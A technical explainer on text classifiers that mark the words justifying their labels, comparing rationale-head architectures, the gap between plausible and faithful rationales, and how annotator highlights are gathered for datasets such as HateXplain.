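# Text classifiers trained to mark the words that justify their labels

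## What a rationale head is and what counts as a good rationale

A text classifier assigns texts labels from a fixed set. It might separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, flag posts as hate speech, or attach billing codes to hospital discharge notes. Most classifiers output only the label, so anyone who doubts it can do little except reread the text. A rationale head is a second output that marks the words offered as justification for the label. These words are called the rationale, and the head learns to mark them from texts in which people highlighted their own reasons for the label.

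The thirteen-word restaurant review "The food was cold and the waiter ignored us but parking was easy" should be labeled negative. An annotator (a person who labels texts for training) highlights "cold", "ignored" and "us" as the reason for that label. These three words are the human rationale.

### From text to label

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models have a fixed vocabulary, and they build any word missing from it out of smaller pieces. The original English version of BERT, the most widely used model of this type, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, give the example of Mt. Sanitas, where "Sanitas" is split into "San" and "itas". The words in the restaurant review are all common, so each can count as a single token here.

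The encoder comes next and makes up nearly all of the network. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in BERT) that reflects both the token and its context. "Cold" gets a different vector in "the food was cold" than in "I caught a cold". BERT's encoder is bidirectional, meaning that words on both sides of a token affect its vector. The vector for "cold" can therefore also carry information about other words in the sentence, such as "waiter" or "parking".

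The classification head predicts the label. BERT places a marker token in front of every text, and the marker's vector represents the whole text. The classification head multiplies this vector by a table of learned weights to get one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the review, it might output 0.92 for negative and 0.08 for positive.

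Training requires a number for how wrong an output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "negative" and the model gave it a probability of 0.92, the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.08 it is about 2.5, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training then slightly adjusts the weights of the head, and usually those of the encoder, to lower the average loss.

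### One probability per token

The rationale head is another small layer on top of the same encoder. It takes every token's vector in turn and applies the same weights to each. Write hᵢ for the vector of token i, v for a learned list of weights of the same length, and b for one more learned number. The probability that token i belongs to the rationale is then

pᵢ = σ(v · hᵢ + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

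The product v · hᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The sigmoid function, σ, then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each token gets its own yes-or-no probability, so the values across a text need not add up to 1. With BERT's vectors, the head has 769 parameters, on top of an encoder with about 100 million. The design is old, and Jurafsky and Martin describe much the same layer for finding the names of people and companies in a text.

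For the restaurant review, the head's output could look like this (the probabilities are invented for illustration):

| Word | Highlighted by the annotator | Rationale probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | no | 0.02 |
| food | no | 0.15 |
| was | no | 0.05 |
| cold | yes | 0.94 |
| and | no | 0.03 |
| the | no | 0.02 |
| waiter | no | 0.31 |
| ignored | yes | 0.91 |
| us | yes | 0.62 |
| but | no | 0.04 |
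| parking | no | 0.06 |
| was | no | 0.03 |
| easy | no | 0.12 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model's rationale is "cold", "ignored" and "us", the same words the annotator highlighted. The token loss trains the head to do this. It is again cross-entropy, computed for each token against a target of 1 if the annotator highlighted it and 0 if not. In practice, the few highlighted tokens get extra weight.

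*Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification* (Melamud, Bornea and Barker, 2019) adds a layer of this kind to BERT and trains it together with the label classifier. In a review of the film *Snatch*, the rationale probabilities averaged 0.13 per word in a sentence calling the film a terrific sophomore effort, and 0.0001 in a plot summary sentence about young men trying to break into boxing.

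In the plain version of this design, both heads read the output of the same encoder, and the classification head does not use the rationale head's output. If someone deleted the rationale head from the finished model, or filled v with random numbers, the classification head would still output 0.92 for negative. Other ways of attaching the head change this, but in the plain version a sensible-looking rationale does not prove anything about the label.

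### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A rationale head provides a built-in explanation: the model outputs the rationale in the same pass as the label. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The largest weights in that linear model indicate the important words. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change to each token's input vector would change the classifier's output.

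Neither LIME nor gradient methods need human highlights, and LIME works on any classifier. But LIME has to run the classifier many times for each explanation, and because it draws altered copies of the text at random, the explanation carries sampling uncertainty (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). Gradients can give counterintuitive results. A rationale head needs almost no computation to run, and it marks the sort of words a person would mark.

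Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that explanations built into a model should not be assumed faithful and should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified". This matters for a plain rationale head because its training target is what an annotator highlighted and includes nothing about the classifier's behaviour. LIME, despite its faults, derives its word weights from what the classifier does when the text changes.

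Token scores can also be trained without human highlights. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) built a single model that labels a text and scores its tokens in one pass. During training, they fed the model altered texts, with the high-scoring words either kept or blanked out, and adjusted the scores according to how the model classified those texts. A "built-in" explanation is therefore one that the classifier produces itself, and it may reflect either human reasons for a label or the words that affect the model's prediction.

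### Plausible and faithful rationales

Two separate standards apply to a rationale. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people would highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility slightly more loosely, as how convincing an explanation is to humans, but researchers usually measure it by overlap with human highlights. Faithfulness is how well the rationale reflects what the model used to reach its label.

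Suppose the restaurant classifier's training data contained the word "waiter" mostly in complaints, because contented customers wrote about the food. The classifier learns to use "waiter" to predict negative. The rationale head, trained on highlights, marks "cold", "ignored" and "us". This rationale is fully plausible, because any reader would accept it, but it is not faithful, because the classifier doesn't depend on those words. Deleting them leaves "The food was and the waiter but parking was easy", and the classifier still outputs negative with nearly the same probability. The problem would become visible only when a customer praised a waiter and the classifier labeled the review negative.

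Measurements also show a gap between matching human highlights and being faithful to the model. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) compares several hate speech classifiers, including an older recurrent network trained to weight words the way annotators had highlighted them. It reports results for two explanations of that network, its own word weights and LIME. The word weights agreed better with human highlights, scoring 0.841 against 0.685 for LIME, where the maximum is 1. But removing the words LIME picked lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.343, while removing the words with the highest weights lowered it by only 0.281. By this test, the word weights were less faithful than LIME, though not by a huge margin.

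Better annotation alone probably would not close the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that for similar reasons nobody can supply training examples of faithfulness. An annotator who can mark why a review is negative still cannot mark why the network called it negative. A token loss on human highlights therefore rewards plausibility directly and can improve faithfulness only as a side effect, for instance because both heads shape the encoder they share.

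The difference is especially clear when the classifier gets the label wrong. If "easy" leads it to label the review positive, a rationale head with a single output per token may well still mark "cold", "ignored" and "us", because people highlighted words like these in the training data. Those words don't explain the positive label.

How much faithfulness matters depends on how people use the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting. They also think that no method can be perfectly faithful, and would rather grade faithfulness by degree than as pass or fail.

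Plausibility also has a weakness, because people can choose different words to justify the same label. A second annotator might have highlighted "waiter ignored us" as a phrase, or added "food". *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) observes that annotators in hate speech detection can reasonably disagree about both the label and the words that support it, and that the usual practice reduces their answers to a single reference answer.

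### From better accuracy to visible reasons

Researchers first used human highlights in text classification to make classifiers more accurate. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used 1,800 film reviews in which one of the three had highlighted the passages that supported the label, between eight and nine per review on average. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which scored a review by adding up the weights of its words. They made contrast copies of each training review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the model to be less confident of the label on the copy than on the original. For a positive review x and a contrast copy v, the word weights w had to satisfy w · x − w · v ≥ μ, where μ is a chosen margin (the method allows some violations, with a penalty). Accuracy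 on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of the 1,600 training reviews, it reached 91.7%.

A side experiment in the same paper bears on faithfulness, though it was designed for another purpose. Zaidan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with some of the text removed. Deleting the highlighted passages reduced accuracy, but deleting everything else reduced it more. The unmarked text therefore held a good deal of usable evidence, and a classifier trained for accuracy on the whole text is likely to use that evidence even though an annotator didn't mark it.

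The 2007 classifier learned from highlights but did not output any. Near the end of the paper, Zaidan and colleagues proposed a model that would predict both labels and highlights, trained to maximise the probability of the labels times the probability of the highlights. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of a label loss and a highlight loss, which is also the form of the joint objective behind a rationale head. Unlike a plain rationale head, which has its own weights, the 2007 proposal made the predicted highlights depend on the classifier's weights, so a feature that strongly favoured the label was more likely to be highlighted.

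*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) brought rationales to neural text classifiers. For each sentence, its model estimated the probabilities that the sentence supported a positive label, supported a negative label, or was neutral. It weighted each sentence by the larger of the two supporting probabilities, summed the weighted sentences to represent the document, and predicted the label from that sum, so the rationale scores affected the label. On the film reviews the model reached 90.43% accuracy, against 85.59% for a plain network of the same family and 88.89% for a re-implementation of the 2007 method. A variant that learned which sentences were important from the labels alone reached 86.69%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the highlights. The model could also show a user its highest-scoring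 sentences as the rationale for the label.

### Moderation and medical coding

Content moderation is one current application. Eilertsen and colleagues report that Meta alone processes more than seven million hate speech appeals a month, and they hope that marked words will support better decisions and more trust. Their model has no separate rationale head. Instead, they train the encoder's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, to match human highlights. They tested the model on two research datasets, one of 20,148 English texts and one of 7,000 Portuguese texts, but not in a live moderation queue. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same method with expert highlights of the words that carry a moral judgement, such as one about harm or loyalty.

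Written explanations are now an alternative to marked words. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model writes a reason before its verdict. This helps with insults that rely on irony or allusion, where no single word is offensive. But written explanations are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human-written explanations as their example of explanation with no faithfulness guarantee.

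Clinical coding translates a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals use for billing, audits and reimbursement. The records are long, and there are thousands of codes. The professional coder who has to sign off a code cannot verify or revise it without the supporting passage, as *From Documents to Spans* (2026) notes. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) found that a model trained on marked evidence was better at extracting the exact passages human coders had marked than methods without such training.

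The obstacle is a shortage of highlights to train on. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark evidence in 150 discharge summaries, enough to test a model but hardly enough to train one. For training, they had a language model, Gemini 2 Flash, mark the evidence in about 122,000 documents.

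## Where to attach the rationale head

The plain design keeps the rationale head and the classification head separate. Builders have also tried passing the predicted label to the rationale head, using the classifier's own attention weights as the rationale, and letting the rationale probabilities decide how much each token counts towards the label. In all of these designs the classifier still reads the whole text. Extract-then-classify models, which show the classifier only the marked words, are a separate family. (Names are a poor guide here. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*, call their system "multi-task", which is also a common name for parallel heads, but its label predictor reads only the extracted words.)

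A simple way to compare the designs is to ask whether changing a trained model's rationale by hand could change the label it predicts.

### Parallel heads on a shared encoder

Write h₀ for the marker token's vector, W and c for the classification head's learned weights, and q for its class probabilities. The two heads output

q = softmax(W h₀ + c)

pᵢ = σ(v · hᵢ + b), for each token i.

The encoder computes all the vectors from the text, using its weights θ. The label and the rationale therefore both depend on the text and θ. The label also depends on W and c, and the rationale on v and b.

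Deleting the rationale head leaves every label and its probability unchanged because neither v nor b appears in the formula for q. Someone could freeze the rest of the model and train a new v and b to mark the first word of every review. The rationale for the restaurant review would then be "The", and the label would still be negative with probability 0.92. If a parallel-head model's rationales fit its labels, that is a result of training, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it for the next text.

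Some developers rely on this property. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, gave language models a classification head and a second head that learned to reproduce written reasoning from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training, they switched the reasoning head off, so the classifiers ran as fast as ordinary ones. In single training runs, their average scores on seven language-understanding tasks were 0.65% to 5.47% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same models trained without the reasoning. The content of the reasoning mattered, since one model's average score fell from 87.5 to 82.5 when the training texts were paired with reasoning that belonged to other texts. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a similar classifier of toxic messages, with extra heads for threats and extremism that shape the encoder during training and are not used afterwards.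 A parallel rationale head also shapes the encoder during training and has no effect on the label afterwards, but the builder leaves it on and shows people its output.

Leaving the head out of training can produce a different classifier, even though deleting it after training does not, because the token loss also adjusts the encoder. Let tᵢ be 1 if the annotator highlighted token i and 0 otherwise. Without class weighting, the gradient of the token loss with respect to hᵢ is (pᵢ − tᵢ)v. If the annotator highlighted "cold" and the head gives it a probability of 0.3, the gradient is −0.7v, and training changes θ so that the vector for "cold" moves in the direction of v. The encoder also uses θ to compute h₀, so the label may come to depend on different words.

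In BERT, a rationale head that reads the final token vectors hᵢ is connected rather loosely to the classification head, which reads h₀. The last layer computes h₀ from the vectors of the layer below, so the classification head never uses the final token vectors. Training can therefore lower the token loss by encoding information about highlights in those vectors while h₀ changes little, and the joint objective does not penalize this.

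In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of using the same human highlights on film reviews: a rationale tagger on a shared BERT encoder, and supervised attention, which trains the classifier's attention weights to match the highlights. The table shows the percentage of labels each model got right.

| Training method | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
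|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Labels and a parallel rationale tagger | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Labels and supervised attention | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

The highlights clearly contained information that could improve the labels, but the parallel tagger passed on only a little of it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) suggest that the tagger may learn too little from the highlights, or that the classifier may not fully use what the tagger learns. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, though the second is plausible because the tagger and classifier use separate final vectors.

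Sharing an encoder seems to help the rationale head more than the label head. In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) trained a rationale head on BERT with and without a label head beside it. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that annotators had highlighted) with recall (the share of highlighted words that the model marked). On film reviews, F1 rose from 14.2 to 34.8 out of 100 when the model also learned the labels. Recall rose from 11% to 28%, while precision fell from 68% to 61%. F1 rose less on a fact-checking task (80.1 to 83.7) and on reading comprehension (60.9 to 64.0). Label scores stayed within about a point of those of a classifier trained on labels alone.

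Zhang, Rudra and Anand took their final output from a second classifier instead of using these labels. The second classifier receives only the marked words, because they wanted to attribute each prediction to its rationale and saw no clear way to do that for a classifier with access to the full text.

Parallel heads are attractive mostly for practical reasons. The model produces both outputs in one pass, and a team can still train label prediction on texts without highlights. The team can also add a rationale head to a classifier already in use. If it freezes θ, W and c and trains only v and b, the labels don't change, so all earlier accuracy tests remain valid. But as in the deletion argument, this is because the label does not depend on the rationale head.

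### Classify, then extract

A parallel head with one output per token marks the same words whichever label the classifier chooses. In a classify-then-extract model, the rationale head receives the label as an extra input. With y for the label, x for the text and e for the list of ones and zeros that says which tokens are in the rationale, the model follows the product

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x).

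This is the chain rule of probability and holds for any labels and rationales. Parallel heads replace the last factor with p(e | x), which assumes that the label adds no information about the rationale once the text is known. That assumption is plainly wrong for a review that both praises and complains.

The simplest way to use the label is to learn separate rationale weights for each one:

pᵢ = σ(v_y · hᵢ + b_y).

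Given "negative", such a head could mark "cold", "ignored" and "us" in the restaurant review. Given "positive", it could mark "easy".

In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020), Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues built a more elaborate version on BERT. Their tagger is a conditional random field (CRF), which scores a whole sequence of marks instead of one token at a time. It adds up a score for each token and a score for each step between neighbouring tokens, such as from a marked word to an unmarked one, so it can favour unbroken phrases over scattered words. The token scores use one set of weights for positive reviews and another for negative ones, so "brilliant" is more likely to enter the rationale if the classifier has labeled the review positive.

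The factorisation suits projects with many labels and few highlights. In logarithms, the training objective is

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all n labeled texts + Σ log p(eⱼ | yⱼ, xⱼ) over the m highlighted texts.

Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues had 25,000 labeled film reviews for training and another 1,200 with highlights, so fewer than 5% of their reviews were highlighted. The reviews averaged more than 600 words, long enough for a reader to want help checking a label. Their results below are averaged over five training runs.

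| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 93.1 | none |
| Tagger alone | none | 42.6 |
| Both, with a shared encoder | 93.3 | 45.4 |
| Both, and the tagger receives the predicted label | 93.2 | 46.3 |
| Both, and the tagger receives the correct label | 93.3 | 46.8 |

The full method improved F1 by 3.7 points and did not change accuracy. Sharing the encoder with the classifier contributed 2.8 points of the gain, and passing the label to the tagger added 0.9. On a second task, detecting propaganda in news sentences, the tagger alone scored 39.1 and sharing the encoder raised this to 41.5. Also passing the predicted label lowered the score to 41.2, whereas passing the correct label raised it to 45.0. The classifier was often wrong on this task, and sentences without propaganda have no highlights, so a wrong "no propaganda" label presumably led the tagger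 to mark little or nothing.

In this design, the label influences the rationale, but not the other way around. The factor p(y | x) does not contain e, so the deletion argument applies as before, and removing the tagger leaves every label unchanged.

Passing the label also has a drawback that F1 does not measure. If the classifier wrongly labels the restaurant review positive, a parallel head's "cold" and "ignored" at least contradict the label, so an attentive reader may notice the error. A label-conditioned tagger would mark "easy", which makes the wrong label look justified. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues suggest running the tagger once for each label when the classifier is unsure, so that a reader can compare the evidence for each. That seems a sensible default for any label that matters.

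They call the marked words evidence, meaning text that lets a user check a label quickly. They distinguish this from an explanation of the model's behaviour. For instance, the word "horror" may sway a classifier in "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", but no expert would highlight it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, developed the design further in a system called AT-BMC. It passes the label as an embedding, a learned vector u_y for each class, which it adds to every token's vector before the tagger reads it. Anyone copying this idea should check what comes next in the network. If a purely linear head reads the sum, its score is

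v · (hᵢ + u_y) + b = v · hᵢ + (v · u_y + b).

If a single linear layer scores each token from its vector and the label embedding, the label adds the same amount to every token's score. It can change how many words the head marks, but not whether "easy" scores higher than "cold". Adding a nonlinear layer, or using separate weights for each label, removes this limit. In experiments by Li, Hu and colleagues, the label embedding raised rationale F1 by 0.8 points on film reviews and 1.1 on reading comprehension.

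The second addition is a boundary constraint, which helps the model find where a highlighted phrase starts and ends. Small extra layers predict which tokens begin a phrase and which end one. Another layer takes the vectors of a possible start and end and predicts whether they belong to the same phrase, and errors in this matching add to the training loss. Without the constraint, F1 on film reviews fell from 50.6 to 47.4, the largest drop from removing any single component.

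AT-BMC also uses adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make them harder to classify. Some alterations are tiny changes to the input vectors. Others change names, places and numbers in the text, but only outside the highlighted passages, and keep the original label. The text edits give the highlights a more direct influence on the classifier than a token loss does, because they train it to predict the same label when certain unmarked words change. However, they cover only a narrow set of words and would not stop a classifier from relying on "waiter".

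The full AT-BMC model reached 94.0% accuracy and a rationale F1 of 50.6 on the film reviews, compared with 93.2% and 46.3 for the 2020 model. Its F1 was still above 40 when only 5% of the originally highlighted texts kept their highlights.

The robustness results need more caution. Li, Hu and colleagues attacked the classifiers on 100 test reviews, using programs that swap words until the label changes. Under an attack called PWWS, an ordinary BERT classifier still labeled 3% of the reviews correctly, the 2020 model 4%, and AT-BMC 38%. They also report that the attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 26.9%. That rate counts only reviews that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so if 38 were still correct afterward, only about 52 were correct at the start. This doesn't fit a classifier with 94% accuracy. If 94 reviews had been correct at the start, the success rate would be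 about 60%. The improvement looks real, but probably smaller than the reported success rates suggest. The result also shows only that the label is more stable under attack, and the label could still depend on words outside the rationale.

### Supervised attention

A builder can also skip the rationale head and use the attention weights that the classifier already computes. Each layer of BERT's encoder updates each token's vector using a weighted average of information from all tokens. The weights in each average add up to 1, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel. Supervised attention takes one set, or an average of several, as the rationale and trains it to match human highlights.

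The version tested by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues uses the weights with which the marker token draws on the other tokens in the last layer. Call these weights aᵢ. The target rᵢ divides a total of 1 equally among the highlighted words, so "cold", "ignored" and "us" get one third each and the other words get practically nothing. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

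L = Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ / aᵢ).

If the classifier gives "cold" and "ignored" weights of 0.1 each and "us" a weight of 0.05, the loss is about 1.4. The loss is zero when each of the three words has a weight of one third. Researchers differ on which layer and which set of weights to supervise, and on which loss to use. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares several losses, including the mean squared difference between the weights and the highlights.

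The deletion argument fails for this design because the classifier needs the attention weights to compute h₀, and changing them by hand may change the label. But the label can still depend on words with low weights, for two reasons. First, by the last layer, the vector for "cold" already contains information from other words, possibly including "waiter", so a high weight on "cold" can also bring in information from "waiter". Second, each layer carries forward the marker token's previous vector, which earlier layers may have filled with information from anywhere in the text.

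In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether classifiers behave this way. They trained sentiment classifiers with supervised attention in the last layer, then estimated each token's influence with methods that the training had not targeted. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked human-highlighted tokens above the rest, with 50 for random order and 100 for a perfect ranking. The score for the supervised attention weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The score barely changed for DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all layers to the label (58.5 to 58.4), or for a gradient method (50.7 to 50.6). It rose modestly for a third method, ALTI (59.0 to 64.5). The attention weights matched human highlights much more closely after training, but the classifier apparently kept using much the same words as before.

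They strengthened the link by supervising a quantity that combines the attention weights of all layers and requiring it to match the highlights closely. This raised the DecompX score to 76.9 but lowered label F1 on the test set from 94.4 to 91.1. Applying the same strict requirement to last-layer attention alone left the DecompX score at 57.6, no better than without supervision. Supervising only the last layer therefore looks like a bad choice for a builder who wants the rationale to reflect the classifier, even though it takes the least compute and is probably the most common approach.

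The case for supervised attention is stronger when the aim is accuracy. It adds no new weights to train, which helps when highlights are scarce. In the film review experiments by Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, it produced the best rationales with fewer than 100 highlighted reviews. With more than 100, their label-conditioned tagger did better, and with all 1,200 it had an F1 score of 46.3, compared with 43.1 for supervised attention.

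However, the accuracy gains are unreliable. Kamp and colleagues tried supervised attention with four models on 14 task versions and found an average improvement on only six to eight of them, depending on the model. BERT's relative improvement at recognising arguments was 14% on topics absent from its training data and 1% on familiar topics. Ferreira and colleagues also saw gains on some unfamiliar data, but concluded that greater reliance on the highlighted words did not seem to cause them.

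### Feeding the rationale into pooling

The rationale head can also go before the classification head, so that the rationale probabilities help determine the classifier's input. This works when the model represents a text by pooling its token vectors into a weighted average. The 2016 network by Zhang, Marshall and Wallace did something similar with whole sentences.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, apply the idea to single tokens in CHARM, a system that detects moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty in online posts. Its encoder is an adapted version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A rationale selector, trained on human highlights, gives each token a probability. An extra penalty, the squared difference between neighbouring probabilities, encourages it to mark whole phrases. The model turns these probabilities into a set of pooling weights a^rat and mixes them with the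 encoder's ordinary weights a^base:

a = (1 − α) a^base + α a^rat

u = Σ aₜ hₜ.

The vector u represents the text in the later steps that lead to the label. The model learns α, a number between 0 and 1, during training. For example, suppose α is 0.6 and "waiter" has an ordinary weight of 0.30 and a rationale weight of 0.05. Its final weight is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the rationale halves the word's weight without removing the word.

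In this design, changing the rationale can change the label. If other weights a′ replace a^rat, the text vector changes by α Σ (a′ₜ − aₜ^rat) hₜ. The size of α therefore limits the rationale's influence, and the formula sets no minimum for α. If training drives α close to zero, the model effectively becomes a parallel-head model, so a reviewer needs to know the learned value of α before assessing the rationales.

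Even a large α would not confine the classifier to the marked words, because each token's vector reflects its context, as with attention. CHARM also uses information that bypasses pooling. A dictionary-based tool scores the whole text for seven kinds of cooperation, and CHARM combines those scores with u to predict the label.

When Fu and Rizoiu retrained CHARM without rationale supervision, its F1 for moral themes fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on a set of Twitter posts and from 0.67 to 0.60 on short descriptions of moral violations, but did not change on news articles. The rationales changed far more. Removing the marked words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.25 with supervision and 0.04 without it. Keeping only the marked words lowered it by 0.02 with supervision and 0.20 without it. These results suggest that the rationale matters to CHARM's labels. They don't show how much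 of that is due to pooling, because the comparison model never learned to mark rationales. A parallel-head version trained on the same highlights would be a better comparison.

### A head that writes its explanation

If the encoder is a language model, the second head can write an explanation in sentences. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a classification head to Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the model's text-generating head, which writes an explanation followed by its own label. The two labels can differ. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital and 0.87 for judging whether a study supports a clinical claim. A separate language model found the explanations nearly always consistent with the written label, but Yoon and colleagues did not check them against the classification head's label. A doctor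 could therefore see a low probability of death alongside an explanation of why the patient will die.

| Design | Direction of influence at prediction time | Annotation needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | None between rationale and label | Labels for all texts, highlights for some | The rationale head cannot alter a label, and the label need not rest on the marked words |
| Classify, then extract | Label to rationale | Labels for all texts, highlights for some (100 or more in the film review tests) | The rationale takes the predicted label into account, but the label does not depend on the rationale |
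| Supervised attention | Attention weights to label | Labels for all texts, highlights for some (fewer than 100 can help) | The weights take part in computing the label, but words with low weights may still decide it |
| Rationale-steered pooling | Rationale to label | Labels for all texts, enough highlights to train the selector | The rationale affects the text vector in proportion to α, and unmarked words still count |
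| Written explanation (CLSGen) | None between the classification head and the explanation | Labels and written explanations, which a language model can supply | None, and the explanation may support a different label |

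## Collecting and preparing the rationale labels

With any design, the token loss needs a target for every token, but annotators highlight only a few stretches of text, and their highlights differ. Turning these highlights into targets takes several decisions, each of which affects which words the rationale head learns to mark.

### What to ask annotators for

An annotator can mark just enough words to justify the label, or every word that supports it. In the restaurant review, "cold" alone is enough for a negative label. But if the annotator stops there, "ignored" gets a target of 0, and the token loss penalizes the head for marking a valid reason. Two annotators who read the review the same way may also mark entirely different words. Asking for every supporting word avoids both problems. It also suits later tests that remove the marked words, because an unmarked reason can keep the predicted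 label from changing. On long documents, marking every supporting word may cost too much. If annotators mark only some of them, a missing highlight is only weak evidence that a word doesn't matter.

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) observes that earlier projects told crowd workers to mark important text without defining importance. It compares several of these vague instructions with versions that add worked examples or a "span guide" that encourages workers to mark complete phrases. With a span guide, workers would probably mark "waiter ignored us" instead of "ignored". Either is a reasonable target, but the choice should be written into the instructions before annotation starts.

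Dataset builders should also decide whether annotators will justify their own labels or labels they are given. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), dataset builders usually give annotators the correct label and ask them to highlight the words that support it. In that paper's own study, annotators chose the labels themselves. Annotators who disagree with a label they are given will still find words to mark, but those words may be poor evidence.

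Highlighting takes longer than labeling alone. The annotator has already read the text, so a short post may need only a few extra clicks, but a film review with eight or nine passages to mark takes much more work. The safest way to estimate the extra time is to time a pilot batch with and without highlighting.

Training annotators also takes time. For *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), the researchers first tried to recruit crowd workers, who had trouble opening the annotation tool and understanding every part of the task. After several attempts, the researchers instead personally instructed two students and a member of their own team. These three annotated 104 samples over several weeks, including three samples that they saw twice to check each annotator's consistency. Three samples are too few to measure consistency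 well, but the check takes little effort and is worth repeating with more samples.

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) is a hate speech project in Hindi, Telugu and English. Agreement between its annotators on the highlights started at 61–80%. After extra guidance sessions, the annotators marked the texts again and reached overall agreement scores of 81 to 85 out of 100. Higher agreement makes the training targets more consistent, though some of the gain may come from annotators learning what the project leaders wanted.

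### HateXplain and HateBRXplain

The standard dataset for this work is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Mathew and colleagues gave 621 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk a trial batch of 20 posts and kept 253 of the workers. Three workers then labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the class. This gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The analysis excluded the remaining 919 posts, on which all three workers chose different classes.

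If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified that label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23. Mathew and colleagues tried to return each post to the workers who had labeled it, but couldn't always do so. Some people may therefore have highlighted words to justify a label they would not have chosen.

Agreement between annotators is modest. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The original figure for the labels was 0.46.

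Mathew and colleagues used lists of hateful and offensive terms to find the posts. The three content words highlighted most often in hateful posts occur in 30% of all such posts, and the three highlighted most often in offensive posts occur in 47% of those. A rationale head trained on these posts can therefore get many of its marks right by learning a short list of slurs.

HateBRXplain, a Brazilian Portuguese counterpart with two classes, contains 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, on politicians' posts from the second half of 2019. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports two expert annotators, but *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, which adds moral annotations to the same comments, reports three. Agreement is much higher here, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights. The annotators' expertise is probably one reason, but the platform, topic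 and number of classes also differ.

### Texts with nothing to mark

HateXplain has no highlights for normal posts, and sentiment datasets have none for neutral texts. One solution is to drop the class, as *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) does with neutral tweets. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* also discards neutral sentences, because a rationale for neutrality is "ill-defined". This doesn't work for a moderation system, which needs its normal class.

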